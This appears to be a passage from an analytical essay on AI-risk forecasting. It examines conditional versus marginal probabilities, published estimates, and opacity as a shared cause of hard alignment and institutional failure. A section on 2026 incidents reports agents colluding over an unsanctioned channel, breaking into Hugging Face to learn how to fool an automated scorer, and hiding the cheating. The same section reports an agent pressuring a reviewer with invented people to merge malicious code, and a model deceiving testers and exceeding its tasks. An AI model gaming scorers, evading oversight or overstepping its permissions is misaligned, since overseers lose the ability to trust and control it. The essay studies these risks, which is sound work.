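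The argument for negative dependence relies heavily on institutions failing often when alignment is easy, which is hard to believe for F as defined here. Complacency can lead people to skip precautions, but most systems would be safe anyway when alignment is easy. Positive dependence therefore seems more likely, although it is weaker if one dangerous system anywhere in the world counts as failure. In that case, F is likely by 2070 however hard alignment is, and the two conditional probabilities could both be close to 1.

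### The incidents of 2026

Two warning shots of roughly the kind Carlsmith described occurred in July 2026. In the larger one, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident, and METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

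Greenblatt, one of the three, published a summary under the same title (2026). Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. They also looked for ways to hide the cheating. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack.

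Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, found the incident far more severe than expected. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, so they left plenty of evidence. Future agents could be more careful, and AI companies could cover up the problem. Hard alignment could therefore stop producing visible failures just as the systems become more dangerous.

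The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

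AISI warns against reading too much into this. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it isn't sure how far they understood that their targets were real. In some runs it also set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed there was no legitimate solution. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI, whose job is to study these risks, also admits that it didn't reconsider internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

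AISI then did much of what a corrective feedback loop requires. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, contacted the people affected, began tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring, and published an account of what had happened. In October it followed with a study of why the model had acted as it did.

US states also reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a joint letter, dated August 4, from a coalition of 15 states (City & State PA, 2026). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. California sued OpenAI in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The suit accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls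 OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

OpenAI's biggest visible sacrifice in response was to cancel a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People in the company had expected it to be a major improvement on the previous version.

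OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that same month, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). The cancelled model had been planned for October, so the delay was about a month. This is good evidence that a leading company will accept a short delay for safety, but P(F|H) depends on what companies will do when safety takes years.

Binding rules have been slower. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. One would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers doubt that EU law covers this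 kind of testing, because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that neither the US nor China signed.

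These responses count against one of MIRI's predictions. In 2025 it wrote that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won’t be news". In 2026 such behavior was news for months and led to lawsuits and draft laws. But MIRI thinks the situation requires everyone to stop building more powerful systems, and nobody has.

It is also unclear whether anyone has fixed the cause. METR has called for independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, 2026). The investigation at OpenAI didn't cover the fixes, so they could be the superficial kind that Carlsmith warned about.

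### Why one history can't settle the question

The commuter could count late trains over 100 mornings, but there is only one history of AI. Even in 2070, when people know whether F happened, they will have only one outcome to go on. If alignment is hard and institutions cope, that could be because coping was likely or because they were lucky.

We also don't know which kind of world 2026 belongs to. If alignment turns out to be hard, the year's events are evidence about P(F|H). If it turns out to be fairly easy, and the July incidents were problems that developers soon learned to train away, the year's events are evidence about P(F|not H). The sign of the dependence depends on which of these probabilities is larger, and in either case we can't see how the same institutions would have behaved in the other kind of world.

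The responses also aren't independent tests of institutions. The letters, the subpoena and the California suit all followed the same attack, and the officials behind them knew what the others were doing. Counting each as a new success would make institutions look more reliable than the evidence shows.

The events of 2026 can still shift an estimate a little. Suppose someone thinks P(F|H) is either 40%, because institutions respond well to warnings, or 80%, because they don't. They find the two equally likely, so their overall estimate is 60%. Lawsuits and a cancelled model fit the first view somewhat better, but both can also happen when institutions eventually fail. If the chance of a year like 2026 is 70% on the first view and 50% on the second, the probability of the first view rises from 50% to 58%, and the estimate of P(F|H) falls from 60% to about 57%.

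The incidents are also evidence about H, since they show leading developers' models pursuing goals that nobody intended. If they raise this person's P(H) from 40% to 50%, P(H and F) rises from 24% to about 28%, even though the person now thinks slightly better of institutions.

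## Do published estimates condition one premise on the other?

Published estimates mostly do. The best-known ones are calculated by multiplying conditional probabilities, so their formulas are correct. It is harder to tell whether the numbers in them are conditional too, because a 50% looks the same whether or not its author assumed the other premise was true when choosing it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

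Carlsmith's 2021 report has six premises, and he gives each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The report is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

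| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
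| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the individual premises, so we can't tell from it whether he had become more worried about alignment, about institutions or about how soon APS systems will arrive.

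H is a wider version of premise 3, and premise 4 comes closest to F. If deployed systems have done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, institutions have failed to prevent the use of dangerous misaligned systems. But institutions could also fail without that much damage, for example if a dangerous system is in use but its abilities are limited. On Carlsmith's numbers, the probability of F given the first three premises is therefore at least 65%. Premise 5 is also partly about institutions, since it requires that nobody stops the damage from growing.

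Premise 3 isn't purely technical either, because how attractive a system is to deploy depends partly on regulation, legal liability and the risk of a public backlash. Carlsmith considers all of these when he chooses 40%. Better regulation could therefore make premises 3 and 4 both false. H avoids some of this overlap because it compares aligned systems with useful ones, and bad publicity doesn't make a system less useful.

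Carlsmith clearly has dependence in mind in discussing premise 4. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once he assumes premises 2 and 3. If both are true, developers are probably building systems that would be misaligned in use, and some will be tempted to deploy them anyway.

He doesn't say what it goes up from, so this example uses invented numbers to show how forgetting this step affects the estimate. Suppose premise 4 has a 20% chance of being true if premises 1 and 2 are true but premise 3 is false, and a 10% chance if premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false. If premise 1 is false, nobody can deploy APS systems, so the chance is zero. The table shows how the final estimate changes if someone with these beliefs assumes fewer of the earlier premises when estimating premise 4, but gets everything else right.

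| Premises assumed when estimating premise 4 | Probability of premise 4 | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 65% | 5.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 38% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 32% | 2.6% |
| None | 21% | 1.7% |

Using the marginal probability for premise 4 cuts the estimate by two-thirds. The largest drop comes from failing to condition on premise 3, but failing to condition on premise 1 also lowers the estimate. Premise 1 of Carlsmith's argument already removes the 35% of worlds where APS systems don't arrive, so averaging over them again in premise 4 discounts for slow AI progress twice.

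The same mistake with premise 5 would be worse. Premise 5 refers to "this" power-seeking, so it can be true only if premise 4 is. If it also requires the first three premises, its marginal probability is the 5.4% in the last column of the first table. Using 5.4% instead of 40% would give a final estimate of 0.7%.

For premise 3, we can calculate the error from Carlsmith's own figures. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out premise 2, he lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35%, because fewer misaligned systems would be attractive enough to deploy if incentives were weak. This implies a probability of 15% when incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Had he used 35% in the six-premise version, his estimate would have been 4.5% instead of 5.1%. That error is small compared with those in the table, mainly because he gives strong incentives an 80% probability.

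### The survival-story method

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end, with their four ways for humanity to survive: a technical plateau (the science proves too hard), a ban, alignment, and oversight (people detect and disable dangerous systems). The probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

P(no plateau) × P(no ban | no plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau, no ban) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed)

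To show how this works, they invent several people with different views. Each percentage below is the chance that a layer succeeds if the layers to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
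| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. The paper calls a ban a "cultural plateau". It also gives a range of 24% to 81% for someone who puts every layer's chance of success between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴).

Here the ban is in the second column and alignment in the third, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely alignment is to fail in worlds without a ban. The product rule allows either order, but this condition is easy to forget. In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds where extremely powerful AI is possible, alignment would fail in 40. Early accidents lead to a ban in 20 of those 40 worlds, while only 6 of the other 60 have a ban. That leaves 74 worlds without a ban, and alignment fails in 20 of them, or 27%. A forecaster who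 uses the overall figure of 40% instead gets 74% × 40% = 29.6% for worlds with neither a ban nor alignment, when the correct figure is 20%.

The mistake makes the estimate too high in this example. It would make the estimate too low if bans were less common in worlds where alignment fails, perhaps because competition is fiercer there.

### Are the challenges independent?

Cappelen and colleagues argue in their introduction that each survival story faces challenges that are "structurally independent of challenges to other stories". The speed of AI progress and the amount of money and talent going into it count against a technical plateau. The race between developers makes a ban difficult. Alignment is difficult because AI systems and humans may compete for resources and control, and oversight is difficult because no safety method is perfect.

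Later they admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight "overlap to some extent". Most safety methods depend at some point on a person or tool that can fail, which is a problem for both alignment and oversight because surviving for thousands of years requires almost perfect reliability. AI systems in conflict with humans will also be harder to monitor and shut down.

The overlap seems to go further than they admit. They think a ban is unlikely partly because governments and companies will be tempted to build more powerful systems. They expect the same temptation to undermine oversight, since developers with a safe system will give up some control over it in return for more power. They raise it under alignment too, saying that if people built AI systems that left Earth without harming anyone, the companies would go back to working on systems they could exploit. So three of the four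 stories could fail for much the same reason, and "structurally independent" is too strong.

Their formula still works because it doesn't require independence, but anyone choosing numbers for it has to account for how the failure of one layer affects the next. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if the chance of a plateau or ban is at most 80%, keeping the risk under 5% requires alignment or oversight to save humanity in at least 75% of the remaining worlds. Alignment and oversight just reach 75% if each has a 50% chance of success and the failure of alignment doesn't affect oversight. If that failure lowers oversight's chance to 30%, they succeed in only 65% of those worlds, and the risk is at least 7%.

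The strong optimist has a bigger problem. This person gives oversight a 90% chance even after supposing that three other layers have failed, each of which also had a 90% chance of working. Most people in that position would start to doubt their optimism. Imagine someone who is 95% sure that the strong optimist's numbers are right and gives the pessimist's numbers the other 5%. Their probability of destruction is

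0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 65.6% = 3.3%

That is more than 300 times the strong optimist's figure, even though this person still gives a technical plateau an 86% chance. The difference comes from what they would conclude if the first three layers failed. They would be about 97% sure that the pessimist was right, because three failures in a row are 729 times as likely on the pessimist's numbers as on the optimist's. They would then give oversight a 12% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues also reject the strong optimist's view, but they do so because of the challenges they have described, not because the four 90% estimates are hard to believe together.

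### Grossi's recalculation

Grossi thinks that 6.25% is too low for someone who has no information about the four layers. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. If alignment fails, some methods of oversight therefore fail with it. He divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each group half of the 50% chance of success. Once alignment has failed, only the second half is left, so oversight has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing:

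0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but an increase from 6.25% to 9.375% is 50%. He may have divided the difference by the new figure instead of the old one.

In his second step, he treats a ban as a crude form of oversight, since it stops dangerous systems by stopping all powerful ones. He splits oversight methods into those that need aligned AI, those that need a ban and those that need neither, and gives each group a third of the 50% chance that oversight works. If the ban and alignment have both failed, only the last group can work, with a 16.7% chance. The risk rises to 10.4%, two-thirds higher than the original figure.

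One reply to Grossi is that the 50% was already conditional. Cappelen and colleagues define the moderate optimist as someone who gives oversight a 50% chance after the other layers have failed. That person has already ruled out methods that need aligned AI, so Grossi's adjustment counts the same failure twice.

Grossi accepts that their formula is correct and already conditional, but he objects to the number. He thinks someone with no information shouldn't give oversight a 50% chance once alignment has failed, because they can work out that some of its methods are no longer available. This objection is fair against anyone who writes 50% in every column for lack of a better estimate, but it doesn't apply to people who supposed that alignment had failed and still thought oversight had an even chance.

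If the 50% is an overall figure for oversight, it covers worlds where alignment succeeds as well as worlds where it fails. Grossi assumes that AI-based oversight always works if alignment succeeds, and alignment succeeds in half of the worlds without a plateau or ban. Those worlds account for the entire 50%, so oversight never works where alignment fails, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 12.5%. Grossi's 9.375% is halfway between this and the 6.25% from the conditional reading, but it doesn't follow from either reading.

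His result also depends on how he divides up the methods. If someone listed ten equally promising oversight methods and only one needed aligned AI, losing that one would reduce the chance of success from 50% to 45%, and the risk would be 6.9%. Grossi notes that his argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule of giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, and that this principle is controversial.

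Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later answered four other commentaries in *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, but they didn't answer Grossi's.

The conditioning looks incomplete in one of their answers, which defends their doubts about alignment. They propose estimating a chain of three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and tries to preserve itself, that humanity treats it very badly, and that a catastrophe occurs given both. They state the condition for the third probability but not for the second, although people might well treat an AI more harshly if it is already seeking power. If so, multiplying by an average probability of bad treatment would make the result too low. They don't put numbers on the chain, and they may have meant the second probability to be conditional, since they ask about treatment "at the relevant point".

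### Upper and lower bounds

In another commentary on the survival stories, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues that a forecaster who lists ways to survive will probably miss some, so the formula gives an upper bound on the probability of destruction. Someone who lists ways to be destroyed, as Carlsmith does, will also miss some and get a lower bound. Carlsmith also says his estimate is a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

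Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Most or all of them might be misaligned and beyond human control, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted such cases as oversight. Dung doubts that this classification helps, because a scenario only affects the estimate if the forecaster thought about it when choosing the number. For the same reason, Dung doesn't think adding a catch-all category for other survival stories would solve the problem.

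Grossi shows how unstable that category would be. Giving it a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. These figures assume that each new story keeps its 50% chance no matter how many others have failed, but Grossi warns that the unknown stories may depend on one another.

In their responses, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add a fifth story for worlds with many AI systems. But they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. The comparison is less convincing for AI because we know the usual reasons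 for missing a party from experience, and we have never seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI.

Dung recommends making both kinds of estimate. The truth should be between them, and if a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one is wrong. For example, nobody could consistently accept both Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% if the two were about the same event. A catastrophe before 2070 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years, so the moderate optimist's figure, which covers the longer period, ought to be higher. But the events differ, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people mostly free in their personal lives, while Carlsmith might.

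These bounds are reliable only if the probabilities are properly conditional. The person who gave the pessimist's numbers a 5% chance thinks that any one layer, taken alone, has a 14% chance of failing. Multiplying four of these marginal probabilities gives a supposed upper bound of 0.04%, far below the 3.3% that their beliefs imply. Negative dependence can likewise invalidate a lower bound, because it makes the product of the marginals too high.

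### Two papers from 2026

Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a decision tree with four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the important decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned. And if they are aligned at first, p₄ is the chance that it can't correct them later when they turn out to be flawed. Doom can come from either kind of failure:

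p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Each probability is conditional on the branches above it, so the structure is sound. As in the survival stories, though, alignment comes after takeover, so the tree should use the chance of misalignment given a takeover, which is probably higher than the chance of misalignment in general. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover because people will hand over decisions to save money and keep up with competitors, and because AI systems may seek power as a result of how developers train them. The first reason applies whether or not the systems are aligned, but the second applies mainly to misaligned ones.

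Suppose transformative AI has arrived in 100 worlds and is misaligned in 40 of them. It takes over in 32 of those 40 worlds and in 24 of the other 60, or 56 in all. The probability of misalignment given a takeover is therefore 32/56, or 57%. Someone who used the overall 40% probability of misalignment would calculate the probability of the first path to doom, takeover by misaligned AI, as 56% × 40% = 22% instead of 32%.

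We can't check whether anyone makes this mistake with the tree, because Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of its four probabilities. They made up values whose totals roughly match the overall risks well-known people have stated in public, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Very different beliefs can give nearly the same total. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives 19%, while setting arrival to 100%, takeover and misalignment to 30% each, and the chance that the AI can't correct its goals to 50% gives 20%.

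Sienicki and Sienicki are the most explicit about dependence, though they don't estimate the risk. They describe several routes to catastrophe, including misalignment, misuse and competition between developers, and refuse to treat them as independent. Competition can weaken safeguards, for instance, and someone misusing AI may rely on an autonomous system.

They also show that conditioning on one event doesn't make everything else independent. They want to know whether, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilization and the loss of human control over the future. Multiplying the three chances of avoidance would be correct only if, after a catastrophe, avoiding one outcome didn't change the chance of avoiding the others. If each chance were 80%, the product would be 51%, but the actual chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from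 40% to 80%.

They also warn that a good policy can make a conditional probability worse while reducing the overall risk, and this applies directly to H and F. The forecaster above had 100 worlds, of which 40 were hard, and institutions failed in 32 of those 40. Suppose that safety research makes alignment easy in 20 of the hard worlds, including 14 in which institutions would have failed. Institutions now fail in 18 of the remaining 20, so P(F|H) has risen from 80% to 90%. That rise alone would suggest that the research had done harm, but P(H and F) has fallen from 32% to 18%.

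### Picking uncertain premises at random

A subtler version of the error can appear when forecasters are unsure of the probabilities themselves. They may write down a range for each premise, or collect answers from several people, and then have a computer pick a value for each premise at random and multiply the values, thousands of times over. Even if the premises are all conditional, picking each value without regard to the others treats a mistake about one premise's probability as unrelated to mistakes about the rest.

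Suppose each of two premises has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and we think both values are equally likely. If the computer picks the two probabilities independently, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.25. If the two probabilities always match, because both depend on how fiercely developers compete, the only possible products are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41.

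Picking the values independently is the same mistake as multiplying marginals. The first premise has an overall probability of 0.5 whether the values are picked independently or move together. When they move together, the probability of the second premise given the first is 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82, because the truth of the first premise is strong evidence that competition is fierce. Independent picks use 0.5 in place of 0.82.

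The choice of average matters too. Some people combine uncertain probabilities with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. In this example the geometric mean is 0.09 whether or not the values move together, so it doesn't show the dependence. The ordinary average gives the probability that both premises are true. If there is a 50% chance that this probability is 0.01 and a 50% chance that it is 0.81, the overall probability is 0.41.

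Growiec and Prettner's made-up values show how large the difference can be in a full model. In a scenario they call "Chances Are Slim", all four probabilities are at least 90%, and the risk is 85%. In "Nothing Ever Changes", none is higher than 20%, and the risk is 0.4%. Someone who thinks one of these scenarios is right, but has no idea which, should put the risk at about 43%. If a computer instead picks each probability separately at random from the two scenarios, the average risk is only about 22%. Most of its picks combine a pessimist's view of one step with an optimist's view of another, which neither scenario does.

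Carlsmith also set all six premises to low or high values, which gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, but he warns that it misses some correlations. Part of the narrowing may come from assuming independence. If each premise had one low and one high value, equally likely, six independent picks would all be low about once in 64 tries. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. If his mood affects several premises at once, their values move together and the range should stay wide.

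## When is a shared cause such as opacity counted twice?

A fact about the world, like a forecaster's mood, can push several estimates up or down together. One such fact is opacity, which means that people can't tell from a system's workings or test results what it will do and why. Opacity makes alignment harder because developers can't check what a system has learned. It also makes institutions more likely to fail because managers and regulators can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

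A cause that affects two events belongs in the estimates of both, so an argument for a high P(H and F) may mention opacity twice. A critic may call this double counting, and is sometimes right, but only when opacity raises an estimate twice where the rules of probability allow its effect once.

### Both uses in Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith first uses opacity to argue that alignment is hard. Engineers make bridges and planes reliable partly by designing them piece by piece, using physical principles they understand, so they can predict how the whole will behave in a wide range of conditions. Developers of machine learning systems choose the architecture, training process and scoring criteria, then let training find a system that scores well. The result is in many respects a black box, and developers have to experiment on it to learn what it can do. Carlsmith adds that they can train bigger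 models, and probably sell them, without understanding them any better.

Tests may not make up for this if systems can recognize them. Carlsmith gives an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he had the program measure each mutant in a separate test environment and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment. Ofria then randomized the test's inputs to disguise it, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed.

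Opacity doesn't guarantee that alignment is hard. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how much of the safety of other technologies came from understanding them and how much from trial and error. Alignment could also remain hard if opacity ended. He suspects that people who understood a system's mechanisms might still struggle to predict an agent much cleverer than they are.

He returns to the same lack of understanding when he asks why anyone would deploy a misaligned system. The people deciding may not know that it is misaligned. Their beliefs depend on how good their tools for checking are and on whether the system has deceived them. Even without deception, they would find it hard to predict its behaviour after release "in the absence of deep understanding of how the system works", and here he refers the reader back to his section on alignment. He expects some people to take the risk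 of deploying on such poor evidence.

His third premise is partly about institutions, because it depends on how attractive misaligned systems are to deploy. A system will look more attractive to managers who overestimate how well they can predict or control it. Anyone who supposes premise 3 is true has therefore partly supposed that managers could be fooled. If they then lower the probability of premise 4 because managers might not be fooled, they count the same doubt twice, and their estimate comes out too low.

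Carlsmith doesn't seem to make this mistake. When he explains his numbers, he cites poor understanding under premise 3, but to support premise 4 he mostly cites careless developers, competition and weak international coordination.

### A model in which opacity is the only link

Suppose advanced AI is opaque (O) in 50 of 100 equally likely worlds. Alignment is hard (H) in 70% of the opaque worlds and 20% of the others, and institutions fail (F) in 80% of the opaque worlds and 30% of the others. Assume also that H and F are independent given whether O is true, so that in each group of worlds, institutions fail equally often whether alignment is hard or easy.

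| | Worlds | Alignment hard | Institutions fail | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque | 50 | 35 | 40 | 28 |
| Not opaque | 50 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 | 31 |

P(H) is 0.45 and P(F) is 0.55, so the marginal product is 0.2475, but the joint probability is 0.31. H and F are dependent overall because both are more common in opaque worlds, even though neither affects the other.

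Now suppose that alignment turns out to be hard. Of the 45 hard worlds, 35 are opaque, so the probability of O rises from 50% to 78%. Hard alignment doesn't make systems opaque in this model, but it is a clue that they are, just as a late train was a clue that there was ice on the line. The probability that institutions fail rises too:

P(F|H) = 0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 30% = 69%

And 45% × 69% = 31%, which matches the table.

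Opacity affects both factors here, and their product is correct. The 45% depends on how often opacity makes alignment hard. The 69% depends on how often institutions fail in the worlds where alignment is hard, most of which are opaque. Removing opacity from the second factor because the first already counted it would lower the 69% back to 55%, and the calculation would then wrongly multiply marginal probabilities.

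The general formula for the gap between the joint probability and the marginal product takes a simple form in this model:

gap = P(O) × (1 − P(O)) × [P(H|O) − P(H|not O)] × [P(F|O) − P(F|not O)]

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. It is zero if opacity affects only one of the two events. It is also zero if the forecaster is certain about O, because a shared cause makes two events dependent only when the forecaster doesn't know whether it is present. If opacity made managers afraid to release anything they didn't understand, the last bracket would be negative and the marginal product would be too high.

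### Two ways of counting it twice

Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates a 69% chance of institutional failure if alignment is hard, then tries to adjust for the correlation between the two, which the 69% already reflects. In this model, hard alignment makes failure 1.25 times as likely (69% ÷ 55%), so they multiply 69% by 1.25 and get 86%. Their joint probability becomes 45% × 86% = 39% instead of 31%.

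The increase from 55% to 69% already accounts for the correlation, so the second increase counts it twice. The forecaster could have caught this error, because they believe that institutions fail in 80% of opaque worlds and 30% of the others, and no mixture of those two rates can reach 86%.

A further increase can be justified if there is a separate reason for it. For example, hard alignment might make safety work slower and more expensive, so that institutions fail more often in hard worlds than in easy ones, even among opaque worlds. Suppose they fail in 30 of the 35 worlds that are opaque and hard, and in 10 of the 15 that are opaque and easy. Among the worlds that aren't opaque, they fail in 5 of the 10 hard ones and 10 of the 40 easy ones. Alignment is still hard in 45 worlds and institutions still fail in 55, but now both happen in 35 worlds, so P(F|H) is 78%. A forecaster can justify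 going from 69% to 78% by citing slower, more expensive safety work. "Correlation" isn't a separate reason, because it includes the effect of opacity.

The other double count assumes opacity throughout. Someone argues that nobody understands these systems, so there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard. They add that, for the same reason, regulators won't spot the dangerous ones, so there is an 80% chance that institutions fail. They then multiply the two probabilities to get 56%.

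The probability of both events given O is 56%. But the forecaster thinks O has only a 50% chance, and if people do understand AI, the chance of both events is just 6%. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 6% = 31%. The mistake can be hard to notice because the factors multiplied to get 56% are conditional probabilities, but they are conditional on O, and the calculation omits P(O).

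In a milder version of this error, the first factor is right, but the second is calculated as if hard alignment guaranteed that AI is opaque, which gives 45% × 80% = 36%. In the model, the probability of opacity given hard alignment is only 78%.

Counting P(O), the probability that AI is opaque, twice makes the estimate too low. Someone thinking only of opaque worlds might say there is a 35% chance that AI is opaque and hard to align, and a 40% chance that it is opaque and institutions fail. Multiplying these gives 14%, but the chance that AI is opaque and both things go wrong is 28%. The product is half what it should be because each factor already includes the 50% chance that AI is opaque.

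### One finding cited as two reasons

People can make the same mistake with evidence. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that parts of its brain seemed to respond to emotions, but they had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, has a similar problem. Several of the field's main methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything.

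This is a reason to worry that developers might trust a false explanation of their own system and that regulators might accept the same explanation from them. An alignment researcher could reasonably cite it for the first worry and a policy analyst for the second.

Suppose someone reads both and thinks a finding like this is twice as likely if advanced AI will be opaque than if it won't. The finding should then raise their P(O) from 50% to 67%, which raises P(H) from 45% to 53%, P(F) from 55% to 63%, and the chance of both H and F from 31% to 39%. But if they treat what they read as two independent reasons for pessimism, they double the odds of O again, which raises P(O) to 80% and the chance of both H and F to 46%. Experiments described later examine how often people count repeated information twice in this way.

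The finding can legitimately affect H and F through P(O), but no evidence supports changing P(O) a second time. A second study could justify raising P(O) to 80%, but only if its result, given the first, were still twice as likely with opacity as without it. Another team running the same method on the same networks would fall far short of that.

### How opaque is AI in late 2026?

In late 2025, the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, still included the remark that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. Researchers have since learned a lot, much of it about neurons.

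Neurons are the units that make up a neural network. Each one produces a number, its activation, and passes it on. Early researchers hoped to understand networks by working out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one well-known case, the same neuron was active for pictures of cats' faces and pictures of the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. So researchers trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

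This detour may have been largely unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely in terms of neurons as in terms of the features that such a second model learns. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one openly available language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, though the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks the field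 misread its early examples of tangled neurons.

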